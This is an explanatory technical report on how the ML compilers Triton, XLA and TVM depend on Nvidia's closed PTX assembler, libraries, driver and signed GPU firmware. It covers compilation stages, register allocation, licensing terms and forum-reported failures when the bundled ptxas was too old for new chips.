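# How far Triton, XLA and TVM depend on GPU vendors' assemblers, libraries and drivers

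## The software between a neural network and the GPU

Triton, XLA and TVM are open-source compilers for machine learning. A programmer describes a neural network as a series of operations on large arrays of numbers, and the compiler turns that description into programs for a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most large networks. On Nvidia's GPUs, all three compilers normally produce code that is still one or two steps away from machine code. Nvidia's closed software then translates it into machine code, loads it onto the chip and starts it. Nvidia's libraries also provide ready-made code for many of the heaviest calculations, so the compilers have less code to generate.

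Engineers care about this dependence because it determines how much of their own system they can inspect or repair. It also matters for AI governance because some proposals would use the vendor's driver or firmware to enforce rules on AI chips, such as by checking where a chip is or limiting how its owner may use it. These checks bind only people who cannot run the chip without that software, so their value depends on who could do without it and how difficult and expensive that would be.

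### One layer as an example

Take a single linear layer, a component that a large language model contains many times over. Its input is a matrix X with m rows, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and k columns. The layer multiplies X by a k × n matrix of weights W, adds a bias b to every row, and passes each resulting number through a function called GELU:

$$Y = \mathrm{GELU}(XW + b), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

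Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. GELU therefore leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.

Let m = 8,192, k = 4,096 and n = 16,384, with every number stored in 16 bits. Each of the mn numbers in the product takes k multiplications and k additions, so the whole product takes 2mnk operations, the count that Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* also uses. For these shapes that is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The bias and GELU touch 134 million numbers once each. Even at a dozen operations per number they come to less than 0.2 percent of the arithmetic. (Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and that adds two more multiplications of the same size.)

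A *kernel* is a program that runs on the GPU. A matrix-multiplication kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to a group of threads, which steps along the k dimension and accumulates the result. The example layer's output divides into 4,096 tiles of 256 by 128, one of the sizes Nvidia lists as most efficient.

The bias and GELU take more time than their share of the arithmetic suggests. If they run as a separate kernel, the GPU has to read the whole 268-megabyte product back from memory and write another 268 megabytes. The V100, an older Nvidia GPU that the guide uses as its example, can do about 139 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. At those peak rates, moving 537 megabytes takes about 7 percent as long as the multiplication. With *fusion*, one kernel applies the bias and GELU to each tile while the tile is still on the chip, which avoids the extra memory traffic.

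Fusion is a major purpose of ML compilers, but its benefit varies widely. In *Deep Learning Compilers*, Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026) measured PyTorch's own compiler on an Nvidia RTX A6000 and found speedups of up to 8.21 times on computations that suit fusion and little improvement on others.

### From the framework down to the chip

| Layer | On an Nvidia system | Who writes it | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
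| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | Meta, Google and many others | Open |
| ML compiler | Triton, XLA, TVM | OpenAI, Google, the Apache TVM project and others | Open |
| Virtual instruction set | PTX | Nvidia | Public specification |
| Assembler | ptxas | Nvidia | Closed |
| Machine code | SASS, inside a cubin | Output of ptxas | Encoding not public |
| Libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL | Nvidia | Closed, except NCCL |
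| User-space driver | libcuda | Nvidia | Closed |
| Kernel module | nvidia.ko and companions | Nvidia | Open |
| Firmware | GSP firmware | Nvidia | Closed and signed |
| Chip | A100, H100, Blackwell | Nvidia | Closed |

Researchers write their networks in the framework, which supplies ready-made layers and computes derivatives automatically. The example layer takes a line or two of Python. A framework can run that layer without an ML compiler. For example, PyTorch can pass the dimensions m, n and k directly to cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, which then picks the tile size by a rule of thumb.

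An ML compiler instead builds kernels for the given network, together with a plan for running them. XLA and TVM compile whole networks, while Triton compiles single kernels that a programmer writes in a language close to Python. Compilers translate the program into an *intermediate representation* (IR), a form between source code and machine code, and ML compilers usually use at least two. Wen and colleagues describe the high-level IR as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges are arrays. The example layer has three nodes in this graph (multiply, add bias, GELU), which fusion merges. The low-level IR specifies memory layout and how the program uses the chip's computing units.

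ML compilers use conventional compiler technology for the final stage of compilation. According to Nvidia's outline of the JAX software stack, XLA, the compiler beneath JAX, passes its code to LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit, which generates PTX.

PTX is an instruction set for a virtual processor. Nvidia documents it fully, but no GPU executes it. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that PTX exists because machine instructions differ between GPU generations. Software that includes its kernels as PTX can run on GPUs released after it was built. For example, a program built in 2018 for the Turing generation still runs on a Blackwell GPU from 2025. Nvidia also describes PTX as a target for compilers of any language and names Triton as one that generates it. For developers of new specialised languages, however, Nvidia expects its compiler library,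 libNVVM, and the associated NVVM IR to be a better choice than writing a PTX generator from scratch.

The assembler, ptxas, turns PTX into SASS, the instructions that the chip executes. According to *Warpline* (2026), a paper on tracing GPU programs, ptxas selects the actual instructions, assigns registers (the chip's fastest storage) and schedules the work. That is a lot for an assembler, and Nvidia itself compares ptxas to a compiler. The software above ptxas has become easier to replace. In *AI as a Compiler* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote PTX for Triton kernels in place of Triton's compiler. Its code ran as fast as the compiler's on 16-bit matrix multiplication, but the PTX still had to go through an assembler.

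SASS is stored in a *cubin*, a binary file that also holds the metadata the driver needs. Each cubin runs on only a narrow range of GPUs. Nvidia gives each GPU a version number, called its compute capability, and a cubin built for version 8.6 also loads on 8.9 but not on 8.0 or 9.0. According to Nvidia's *The CUDA platform*, the company guarantees this compatibility only for binaries created by its own tools and does not support cubins that anyone else generates or edits.

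A compiler can also call a library, which is finished code that other programs use. Three Nvidia libraries contain kernels that the company's engineers have already tuned: cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, cuDNN for convolutions and attention, and NCCL for moving and summing data across many GPUs. Colfax Research (2023), a firm that writes its own GPU kernels, describes cuBLAS and cuDNN as closed-source. JAX calls these libraries only through XLA. When XLA sends the example layer's multiplication to cuBLAS, the open compiler specifies only the operation and its data. Another Nvidia library, NVRTC, compiles CUDA C++, Nvidia's extension of C++, into PTX while a program runs.

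The *driver* is the software that lets a computer use the GPU, and Nvidia likens it to an operating system for the chip. The driver has three parts.

The part of Nvidia's driver nearest the application is libcuda, a user-space library that loads cubins, allocates GPU memory and launches kernels. According to the file list in Nvidia's driver documentation, it comes with its own PTX compiler, so a program that skips ptxas and gives the driver raw PTX still gets its machine code from Nvidia's software. On chips of compute capability 10.0 and later, the driver can also adapt a finished cubin to a related chip when loading it.

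The kernel module sits below libcuda and runs inside the Linux operating system with direct access to the hardware. (The name refers to the operating system's kernel, not to GPU kernels.) Nvidia began publishing the module's source code in 2022, and its driver documentation now lists the open version as the only one that supports Blackwell and later chips.

The third part is *firmware*, software that runs on small processors inside the device. Nvidia's GPUs since the Turing generation contain a GPU System Processor (GSP). Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* says the GSP takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver used to do on the computer's CPU. Nvidia splits its resource manager, the core of the driver, between the CPU and the GSP. The GSP's share reaches Linux users as binary files, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

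### Three kinds of dependence

Users depend on closed layers in different ways. A *functional dependence* exists where the program does not run without the component. Triton depends on the assembler in this way because no GPU executes PTX, so ptxas or the PTX compiler in the driver must translate a kernel's PTX before it can run. Someone could in principle write another translator. Nvidia does not support cubins built with other tools or promise that they will be compatible, but this policy does not block the chip from running them.

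With a *performance dependence*, the program runs without the component, but more slowly. The example layer needs a matrix-multiplication kernel, but not necessarily the one in cuBLAS. In *Triton*, the paper that introduced the language, Tillet, Kung and Cox observed that operations cuBLAS and cuDNN did not support risked using the chip poorly unless experts wrote kernels by hand. Triton grew out of this problem. The slowdown differs from one operation to the next and can shrink as compilers improve. In a large training run, though, a big enough slowdown may rule out the alternative almost as completely as a missing component would.

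A *signature-bound layer* is one that the chip accepts only with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The GSP firmware is one example. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a security processor starts from read-only memory inside the chip at power-on. It verifies the signature on a small loader, which then authenticates and starts the GSP firmware. On Ampere chips, according to *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* in the same documentation, read-only code in the hardware verifies a first piece of firmware, which then authenticates the GSP firmware. Even an outsider who understood the GSP firmware completely could not sign a replacement.

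Volunteers wrote Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs, without Nvidia's help. Nvidia moved functions such as control of the chip's clock speed behind signed firmware, and Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) reported that the change had hurt Nouveau, with no remedy in sight. More engineering could not have solved that problem, though it might be enough to replace a vendor's assembler or matrix library.

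### Why an open licence does not settle the matter

Triton carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. But NixOS, a Linux distribution that records licence terms for its packages, lists the ready-built package of Triton 3.6.0 under both MIT and a category for software that is not free but may be redistributed. The second category applies because the package includes Nvidia's ptxas binary, according to the maintainers' comment. Triton's build script used to download that file automatically, and a July 2024 patch in an Oak Ridge National Laboratory repository removes the lines that did so.

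Triton's licence lets developers change any of its code, but Nvidia's forbids them to reverse-engineer ptxas, which turns Triton's output into GPU machine code. Nvidia's *End User License Agreement*, in its January 2025 version, covers both the CUDA toolkit, which includes ptxas, and the driver. It allows people to redistribute the Linux files unmodified, so packages like Triton's can include ptxas. It licenses the toolkit only for developing applications that run on systems with Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia may end the agreement if it decides to stop providing the software in a particular country.

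The kernel module, by contrast, is an open component in a mostly closed driver, with a closed library above it and signed firmware below. Anyone may read and change its source under the MIT or GPLv2 licence. But a user who builds it has to pair it with the same release of the rest of the driver, and the user-space components are identical whether the open or the closed module is installed. When Nvidia first published the code, it noted that the module worked with the same firmware and CUDA software as before.

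## What Nvidia's assembler does with PTX

A conventional assembler looks up the machine instruction that matches each line of text and writes out the bits. ptxas does this too, but only after rewriting most of the program it is given. In the manual for nvcc, its CUDA C++ compiler, Nvidia calls ptxas "the PTX optimizing assembler". Optimising is most of what ptxas does, and it is a large part of why ptxas is hard to replace.

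### A few lines of PTX and their SASS

Adding the bias in the example layer means reading two numbers, adding them and writing the sum. Nvidia's *PTX Compiler APIs* includes PTX for a kernel that does this for two arrays, with one thread for each pair of numbers. The table shows some lines of that PTX next to the kind of SASS that ptxas produces for an Ampere GPU. The SASS is illustrative because register numbers and instruction order differ between releases.

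| Task | PTX | Typical SASS |
|---|---|---|
| Read the block's number | `mov.u32 %r1, %ctaid.x;` | `S2R R6, SR_CTAID.X` |
| Read the thread's number | `mov.u32 %r3, %tid.x;` | `S2R R3, SR_TID.X` |
| Find the position in the array | `mov.u32 %r2, %ntid.x;` `mad.lo.s32 %r4, %r2, %r1, %r3;` | `IMAD R6, R6, c[0x0][0x0], R3` |
| Find the first number's address | `ld.param.u64 %rd1, [simpleVectorAdd_param_0];` `cvta.to.global.u64 %rd6, %rd1;` `mul.wide.u32 %rd7, %r4, 4;` `add.s64 %rd8, %rd6, %rd7;` | `IMAD.WIDE.U32 R2, R6, R7, c[0x0][0x160]` |
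| Load the first number | `ld.global.f32 %f1, [%rd8];` | `LDG.E R2, [R2.64]` |
| Add | `add.f32 %f3, %f1, %f2;` | `FADD R9, R2, R5` |
| Store the sum | `st.global.f32 [%rd10], %f3;` | `STG.E [R6.64], R9` |

In the SASS column, R7 holds 4, the size of an array element in bytes. The terms that start with "c" refer to locations in constant memory, where the driver puts the block size and the kernel's arguments.

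The PTX uses four instructions to compute an address, while the SASS uses one. The PTX computes the byte offset once and reuses it for all three arrays, but the SASS repeats the multiplication for each array because the chip's multiply-add instruction multiplies and adds in one step. The PTX uses 17 virtual registers, ten of them 64 bits wide, and writes to each only once. The SASS reuses a handful of 32-bit registers. R6, for example, holds the block's number, then the position in the array, then half of an address.

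### The steps inside ptxas

Nvidia has not published the design of ptxas. The most detailed account is *PTXAS v13.0*, an unofficial reference based on a decompilation of the August 2025 version, a 37.7-megabyte program. Its figures are approximate: it gives the number of hidden tuning settings as 1,294 in one sentence and about 2,100 in the next. But its outline agrees with Nvidia's documentation of the program's options and reports.

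ptxas begins by parsing. It splits the PTX into tokens, checks the grammar, and compares each instruction with a list of the operand types that PTX allows and with the features of the target chip. From this it builds an intermediate representation of its own, in which a graph records which instruction needs which result. According to *PTXAS v13.0*, none of this code comes from LLVM.

ptxas then optimises the code and selects instructions. Many of the 159 phases listed in the reference are standard compiler techniques, such as removing repeated calculations, unrolling loops, and replacing short branches with instructions that take effect only under a condition. Others are specific to GPUs, such as those that overlap work on the tensor cores, the chip's units for matrix multiplication. To select instructions, ptxas matches patterns in the graph to instructions that the chip has, which is how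 four lines in the table became one.

Register allocation then assigns the program's virtual registers to the GPU's physical registers. PTX sets no practical limit on virtual registers, but a thread on current Nvidia GPUs can have at most 255 physical ones. For each point in the program, ptxas works out which values later instructions still need, because two values needed at the same time cannot share a register. If there are too many for the available registers, ptxas can recompute a value later or *spill* it, which means storing it in memory and loading it back.

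The scheduler orders instructions so that a thread has other work to do while it waits for a result. A load from memory can take hundreds of cycles, so ptxas tries to start loads early and place unrelated arithmetic after them. It must also record dependencies between instructions, because Nvidia's recent chips leave much of the dependency checking to the compiler. Each SASS instruction carries control bits that set how many cycles the hardware waits before the next one. For operations of unpredictable length, such as loads, the bits also name a barrier that a later instruction must wait on. In the table, the addition must wait until both loads have finished.

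ptxas therefore needs accurate timings for every chip it supports. If a wait is too short, an instruction reads an old value and the kernel returns a wrong number, possibly without any error message. Anyone who writes another assembler needs those timings as well as the instruction encodings.

In the encoding step, ptxas packs each instruction into 128 bits. *PTXAS v13.0* counts about 4,000 routines that do this, each for one variant of an instruction, and 1,361 of them are for a single Blackwell target. There are so many because Nvidia changes both the instruction set and its encoding with each major compute capability.

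Finally, ptxas writes the cubin, an ELF file, which is the format Linux uses for ordinary programs. It has sections for the machine code, the constants, a table of names and, on request, debugging information. Another section holds metadata for each kernel, including the number of registers per thread, the amount of shared memory (on-chip memory that the threads of a block share), the barriers and the stack depth. The driver reads this metadata to set up a launch, so a substitute for ptxas has to write it correctly too.

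### How the register count affects speed

A GPU is made up of many multiprocessors, and on Nvidia's data-centre chips each has 65,536 registers for all the threads that it holds at once. A multiprocessor takes on threads in whole blocks. If a block has 256 threads and each thread needs r registers, the number of blocks that fit is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{65{,}536}{256\,r} \right\rfloor$$

provided that no other limit, such as shared memory, applies first. With 128 registers per thread, a block takes 32,768 registers and two blocks fit exactly. With 168, a block takes 43,008. A second block no longer fits, and 22,528 registers lie idle. The drop is abrupt: at 129 registers per thread there is already room for only one block.

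The second block gives the multiprocessor other work to do during waits. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and each multiprocessor has four schedulers, each of which picks a warp to run. One block provides eight warps, or two per scheduler, and two blocks provide 16, or four per scheduler. Suppose each warp computes for 100 cycles and then waits 300 cycles for memory. Four warps can take turns and keep the scheduler busy for all 400 cycles. Two warps keep it busy for only 200, so the kernel takes twice as long.

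Using more registers per thread can also help, because each thread can hold more data close to the arithmetic units. Fast matrix-multiplication kernels often run few threads with many registers each. Nvidia describes the choice as a trade-off and lets programmers set a maximum number of registers per thread. Setting a maximum of 128 for the 168-register kernel lets the second block fit again, but ptxas may have to spill values to memory, and the extra memory traffic can cancel the gain.

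Nvidia's *Tuning PTXAS for your CUDA kernel* documents an attention kernel for Hopper that, when compiled by ptxas, uses 240 registers per thread and still spills 52 bytes, enough for thirteen 32-bit values. With that many registers per thread, a multiprocessor has room for only eight warps. Compilation took 372 milliseconds, which would add up to a noticeable delay in a program that must compile hundreds of kernels before it can start.

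CompileIQ, a newer Nvidia tool, gives a rough idea of how much speed depends on such choices. Since version 13.3 of the CUDA toolkit, ptxas has accepted a control file that changes its register allocation and scheduling while the kernel's source stays the same. CompileIQ writes these files using evolutionary search over settings that, according to Nvidia, no public compiler flag exposes. Nvidia reports that Meta found speedups of up to 15 percent on kernels from TritonBench, a benchmark collection for Triton, and from Helion, a higher-level kernel language. For code that experts have already tuned, Nvidia's *CompileIQ Documentation* mentions gains of 2 to 3 percent in some cases.

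Those numbers compare ptxas with a better-tuned ptxas, so they do not measure how far a weaker assembler would fall behind. That gap could be much larger. The tool also ties its users more closely to ptxas, since the control files work only with Nvidia's compilers. Nvidia warns that a control file can make compilation fail or the kernel run incorrectly, and advises users to add timeouts and correctness checks.

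### Why open compilers stop at PTX

LLVM can write finished machine code for ordinary processors such as Intel's, but for Nvidia GPUs its NVPTX backend (the part of LLVM that handles this target) produces only PTX text. Developers can then either give the PTX to the driver or run ptxas on it, according to LLVM's *User Guide for NVPTX Back-end*. GCC's *Nvidia PTX Options* shows that GCC, the other major open-source compiler, also generates PTX for Nvidia chips.

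Nvidia does not document the encodings and timings of SASS instructions. To generate SASS directly, LLVM's developers would have to work these out by experiment and repeat the work for each GPU generation. A few outside projects have tried this, and a later section describes their results.

MLIR, the LLVM framework on which many ML compilers build, passes PTX to Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, in a source file called *Target.cpp*. The code generates PTX, saves it to a temporary file, runs ptxas as a separate program and reads back the binary. If it cannot find ptxas, it reports an error and returns no binary. Developers can also build MLIR with Nvidia's PTX compiler library, in which case MLIR passes the PTX to the library in memory. Either way, anyone can inspect the code that produces the PTX, but not the Nvidia code that turns it into a binary.

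MLIR also loads a second Nvidia component, *libdevice*, before it generates the PTX. This is a library of mathematical functions for which the GPU has no single instruction. The GELU function in the example layer needs one of them, because

$$\Phi(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{erf}\left(x/\sqrt{2}\right)\right)$$

and PTX has no instruction for the error function erf. libdevice supplies one, along with powers, logarithms and many others.

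Nvidia distributes libdevice as LLVM bitcode, a binary form of LLVM's intermediate representation. An open compiler can therefore merge the functions into a kernel, delete those it does not need and optimise the rest with the surrounding code. This can add a lot of code. In an example from LLVM's guide, the PTX for a kernel that adds two numbers declares four floating-point virtual registers, but it declares 111 when the kernel instead raises one number to the power of the other.

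Replacing libdevice would be much easier than replacing ptxas. The functions in libdevice have standard mathematical definitions, so developers can write their own versions and check them against known values. Matching its accuracy and speed would take care, but would not require secret information about the hardware.

### What Nvidia guarantees for PTX

Processor makers usually keep old programs running by keeping the old machine instructions. Nvidia says it cannot do this for GPUs without giving up regular chances to improve them, so it guarantees compatibility for PTX instead. The extent of that guarantee depends on the target named in the program's PTX.

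| Target in the PTX | Compute capabilities for which ptxas can compile it |
|---|---|
| sm_90 | 9.0 and all later versions |
| sm_100f | 10.0 and 10.3 |
| sm_90a | 9.0 only |

Nvidia guarantees that PTX for a plain target such as sm_90 will compile for later architectures. The suffix "f" limits PTX to a family of closely related chips, and "a" marks features of one architecture that Nvidia does not promise to keep. The fastest matrix instructions require one of these suffixes. On Hopper, the instruction that lets four warps share a large tensor-core multiplication requires sm_90a. A kernel that uses it for the example layer will not compile for Blackwell, even from PTX, so PTX that must compile for both architectures cannot use that instruction.

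The guarantee also does not extend to older chips. In Nvidia's example, PTX for compute capability 7.0 compiles for versions 8, 9, 10 and 12 but not for 5 or 6. The guarantee does not cover speed either. When ptxas compiles old PTX for a new chip, it can reorder instructions and reassign registers, but it will not give an algorithm from 2018 the tile sizes and data movement that suit a chip from 2025.

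Developers usually combine both forms in a *fatbinary*, which holds several cubins and some PTX. One of Nvidia's examples contains cubins for versions 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6, along with PTX for 7.0. On the older chips, the driver loads a matching cubin. On Hopper or Blackwell, none of the cubins fits, so the driver compiles the PTX. This delays the program's start, although the driver can save the result for next time.

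PTX will work on new GPUs only as long as Nvidia keeps writing translators for it. PTX from today should run on a GPU from 2028, because Nvidia will presumably release a ptxas that supports that GPU. An independent assembler for Hopper would not support the new chip until its developers had worked out the chip's encoding.

### Four ways to run the same closed step

A compiler can avoid the ptxas program quite easily, since Nvidia packages the work of producing final machine code in several forms.

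| Form | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ptxas | As a separate program from the CUDA toolkit | Turns a PTX file into a cubin |
| PTX compiler library | Inside another compiler or application | Turns PTX in memory into a cubin |
| nvJitLink | Inside an application while it runs | Joins separately compiled pieces, and can optimise across them |
| Compiler in the driver | On any machine with Nvidia's driver | Compiles PTX when a program loads it |

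The main difference is convenience. Nvidia explains that the driver combines compiling with loading, while the library separates them, so an application can compile early and manage its own cache of compiled kernels. The library can also support newer PTX than an old driver does. But it accepts the same targets as ptxas under the same compatibility rules, shares most of its options, and produces output that libcuda must still load. A compiler that uses the library still relies on Nvidia's closed translator, packaged differently, to make SASS.

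Mojo, Modular's programming language, has used three of the four. According to *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*, Mojo at first passed PTX to the driver, which compiled each kernel when a model first used it. This made a model's first run unpredictable, and users had to run the model several times to warm it up. Modular then built Nvidia's PTX compiler library into Mojo so that it could compile kernels in advance.

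That solved the start-up problem but tied Mojo to one version of the library. To support new devices such as the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI, Modular had to move to CUDA 13. That release doesn't support GPUs older than Turing or drivers older than version 580, so Mojo's standard package stopped supporting them too. For users with older equipment, Modular added an option to use a copy of ptxas installed on their own system. The company says this completely separates hardware support from what it builds into Mojo. Mojo is no longer tied to a particular release of Nvidia's translator, but users still have to get a different release from Nvidia.

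Nvidia now offers a second intermediate form besides PTX, called cuda_tile, in which a program describes operations on whole tiles of data. Since CUDA 13.3, C++ programmers can mix such code with ordinary kernels. A separate Nvidia assembler called tileiras translates cuda_tile, so a compiler that switches to it from PTX still depends on an Nvidia assembler.

### Who may pass the translator on

Mojo can include the PTX compiler library because Nvidia's licence agreement lists it among the files that developers may distribute with their applications. The list also includes the driver's PTX compiler, nvJitLink, NVRTC and libdevice, but not the ptxas program. Developer tools that are not on the list are for internal use only unless another clause applies.

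The clause on unmodified Linux files seems to cover Triton's bundled copy of ptxas, but it applies only to parts of the toolkit designed exclusively for Linux and similar systems. The wording is unclear on whether that includes the Linux build of a tool that also exists for Windows.

An application that includes the listed files must add substantial functions of its own, and only that application may use them. Developers may not combine the files with open-source code in a way that would require anyone to publish Nvidia's source. Nvidia also forbids disassembling the translator's output to translate it for another company's chips.

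If Nvidia ends the agreement, the developer must stop using the toolkit and destroy all copies, but this does not affect applications it has already distributed lawfully. A compiler company could therefore leave its old releases in circulation, but could not use Nvidia's newer translators to support the next generation of GPUs.

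## Triton: from Python to a finished kernel

Triton is a language and a compiler. A programmer writes a kernel as a Python function, and the compiler turns it into PTX in four steps. The compiler's code for these steps is open source, although it may link in functions from Nvidia's libdevice. Nvidia's ptxas then turns the PTX into a cubin, and libcuda loads the cubin and launches the kernel.

### The example layer as a Triton kernel

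The core of a Triton kernel for the example layer could look like this. The omitted lines work out which output tile to compute and where its data are.

```python
@triton.jit
def linear_gelu(...):
    ...
    acc = tl.zeros((256, 128), dtype=tl.float32)
    for k in range(0, 4096, 64):
        x = tl.load(x_ptrs)         # a 256 × 64 piece of X
        w = tl.load(w_ptrs)         # a 64 × 128 piece of W
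        acc = tl.dot(x, w, acc)
        x_ptrs += 64
        w_ptrs += 64 * 16384
    acc += tl.load(b_ptrs)[None, :]
    y = 0.5 * acc * (1 + tl.erf(acc / 1.41421356))
    tl.store(y_ptrs, y)
```

The GPU runs 4,096 copies of this function, one for each 256 × 128 tile. Each copy goes through the k dimension in 64 steps, adding to the running total `acc`. The last three lines add the bias, apply GELU and write the tile to memory, so the author has done the fusion by hand. The code has no per-thread instructions because Triton's compiler works out what each thread does, which a CUDA C++ programmer would have to specify.

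The `@triton.jit` decorator makes Triton compile the function when the program first calls it. Triton caches the result under a key made from the argument types, the constants, the GPU platform, options such as the number of warps, and certain environment variables, according to Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025). Triton also saves a file for every stage of compilation, so users can inspect the intermediate forms.

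| Stage | What it settles for the example layer | Whose code settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Python function | Tile sizes, order of the work, fusion of bias and GELU | The kernel's author |
| Triton IR | Number formats and constants | Triton |
| Triton GPU IR | Which thread holds which numbers, what goes into shared memory, how far ahead to load | Triton |
| LLVM IR | The operations of a single thread, including the calculation of erf | Triton, LLVM and Nvidia's libdevice |
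| PTX | Virtual instructions and registers | LLVM |
| Cubin | Physical registers, instruction order, waits and encoding | Nvidia's ptxas |
| Loading and launch | Where the code sits in GPU memory and how the kernel starts | Nvidia's libcuda, which Triton calls |

The compiler builds the Triton IR from the syntax tree of the Python function. In PyTorch's published example, a kernel that adds two vectors in blocks of 1,024 numbers, the Triton IR contains almost nothing about the hardware. A load is one operation on a block of 1,024 addresses, with no threads or warps. But the compiler has already specialised the code for its arguments, recording that they point to 32-bit numbers and that the starting addresses are multiples of 16, which later helps it load several numbers at once.

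Hardware details first appear in the Triton GPU IR. PyTorch ran its example on a V100, where the compiler gave each thread four neighbouring numbers, with 32 threads to a warp and four warps to a block. One pass covers 512 numbers, so each thread handles two groups of four to cover all 1,024. For matrix multiplication, Triton has other layouts that match how tensor cores take in and return data.

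Decisions at this stage limit what ptxas can do later. In the example kernel, `acc` holds 32,768 numbers of 32 bits each, which stay in registers throughout the loop on a Hopper GPU. With four warps, or 128 threads, each thread would need 256 registers for `acc` alone, one more than the maximum. With eight warps, each thread needs 128, which leaves 127 for addresses and everything else. Programmers can set the number of warps themselves or have Triton time several settings. Open code therefore settles much of the register problem before ptxas starts.

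LLVM IR describes what one thread does. In PyTorch's example, the additions are ordinary LLVM instructions, but the loads and stores are *inline assembly*, pieces of PTX that Triton inserts and LLVM copies into its output. At this stage Triton also merges in the libdevice code for erf. LLVM then generates the PTX, and Triton runs ptxas on it as a separate program and reads back the cubin.

To start the kernel, Triton uses a launcher that passes the arguments from Python to libcuda. Patches from October 2024 in Nixpkgs, the NixOS package collection, include the Triton source code that built this launcher. Triton generated a short C program for the kernel's argument types, compiled it on the user's machine with an ordinary C compiler, and linked it against libcuda. The release notes for Triton 3.7 list a launcher compiled in advance. This avoids compiling it on the user's machine, but a CUDA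 launcher still needs Nvidia's driver.

### Nvidia's files in an open package

Most users install Triton as a *wheel*, a ready-built Python package. According to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Compiling triton with .github/scripts/*, Triton ships with ptxas and its own copy of libdevice. Users therefore do not need to install the CUDA toolkit to compile a kernel, but they do need Nvidia's driver to run it.

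ptxas is one of six downloads in the build script quoted in ORNL's repository. The others are cuobjdump and nvdisasm, which are tools for inspecting cubins, and three sets of header files, which describe Nvidia's interfaces to a C compiler. All six come from Nvidia's channel on the package site Anaconda. Kernels run without the inspection tools, and libdevice matters only to kernels that use its functions. Every kernel needs ptxas and libcuda, however.

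Users can replace the bundled ptxas with another copy by setting the environment variable `TRITON_PTXAS_PATH`. Triton runs that program with `--version` before using it. In practice, users set the variable to choose between Nvidia's releases. An independent assembler could in principle replace ptxas too, because the interface is narrow, taking PTX as input and returning a cubin.

Linux distributions have had to decide how to handle the bundled ptxas. In a comment in ORNL's repository, a packager points out that ptxas runs on the user's machine, not the one that builds the package, because Triton compiles kernels while a program is running. A distribution therefore cannot run ptxas only at build time and leave it out of the package.

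Nixpkgs marks its package of the Triton wheel as non-free because the wheel bundles Nvidia's ptxas. It also has a recipe for building Triton from source without the bundled copy. But a patch in that recipe points Triton to the ptxas in Nvidia's CUDA package, so users still need Nvidia's binary to compile a kernel.

### When the bundled assembler is too old

The GPU in Nvidia's DGX Spark has compute capability 12.1. Triton compiles for it under the name `sm_121a`. In the Nvidia forum thread *Running Llama-3.1-8B-FP4 get triton error*, one owner described trying to run a compressed Llama model that Nvidia had published. Compilation stopped with a ptxas error that the value `sm_121a` was not defined for the option `gpu-name`.

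Triton reported this as an internal error in its PTX generation, but ptxas had rejected the chip's name, not the PTX. In a forum reply shortly before the January 2026 release of PyTorch 2.10, Nvidia explained that Triton was built against CUDA 12.8 and called the issue "a known pattern from prior architectures". The ptxas in CUDA 12.8 did not support the Spark's chip under this name.

Triton's developers could not have solved this by improving their own code. At most, they could have compiled for an older or related chip. Nvidia noted that kernels for the much older `sm_80` target can run on the Spark because its tensor cores behave similarly, but called this a compatibility feature, not a permanent solution.

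The remedy was a newer ptxas. The forum thread includes settings that make Triton use the copy in the machine's CUDA toolkit. Nvidia recommended using the Triton build that comes with PyTorch or compiling Triton locally, and said that version 3.6.0 had fixed the relevant bugs. The error message came from `ptxas-blackwell`, a separate copy of ptxas for Blackwell chips. Triton 3.7 added a second environment variable for replacing that copy.

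Other users had already had this problem on a different chip. In 2025, an RTX 5070 Ti owner with CUDA 12.9 installed got the same message for `sm_120`, according to *RTX 5070 Ti (Blackwell) + PyTorch Nightly + Triton*. CUDA 12.9 supports that chip, so Triton was presumably running an older ptxas from outside the installed toolkit.

The Spark's owners also had trouble for some time. One describes in *Tensorrt-llm 1.3.0rc5* getting the `sm_121a` error in a software container that Nvidia itself distributes. Another was still getting many such errors in August 2026, according to *Abysmal performance and triton crashes*. These few forum posts cannot show how common the failure is, but they suggest why a fix in one Triton release did not end it: several packages carry their own copy of ptxas, and each has to be updated.

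Triton's users therefore get support for a new chip only after Nvidia releases an assembler for it and the packages that include ptxas adopt the new version. Adopting a new version can go wrong. According to the notes for Triton 3.7, its developers repeatedly raised the version of ptxas for Blackwell and then reversed the change. They also removed an obsolete workaround for a ptxas bug on chips of compute capability 8.9. They can fix bugs in Triton, but they can only work around a bug in ptxas until Nvidia fixes it.

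A suitable ptxas already existed for the Spark, and users only had to get Triton to run it. If Nvidia withheld the assembler for a new chip, no setting would help. Nvidia would find it harder to cut off older chips this way, because existing copies of ptxas would keep working.

### PyTorch's compiler writes Triton code

Many people use Triton without writing a kernel in it. They add a call to `torch.compile` to a PyTorch program, and PyTorch records the network's operations as a graph. TorchInductor, the compiler behind that call, then merges operations where it can and generates kernels for them, normally in Triton if the target is a GPU. According to *TorchTLX* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026), PyTorch's compiler has traditionally concentrated on the graph and relied on Triton for competitive kernels.

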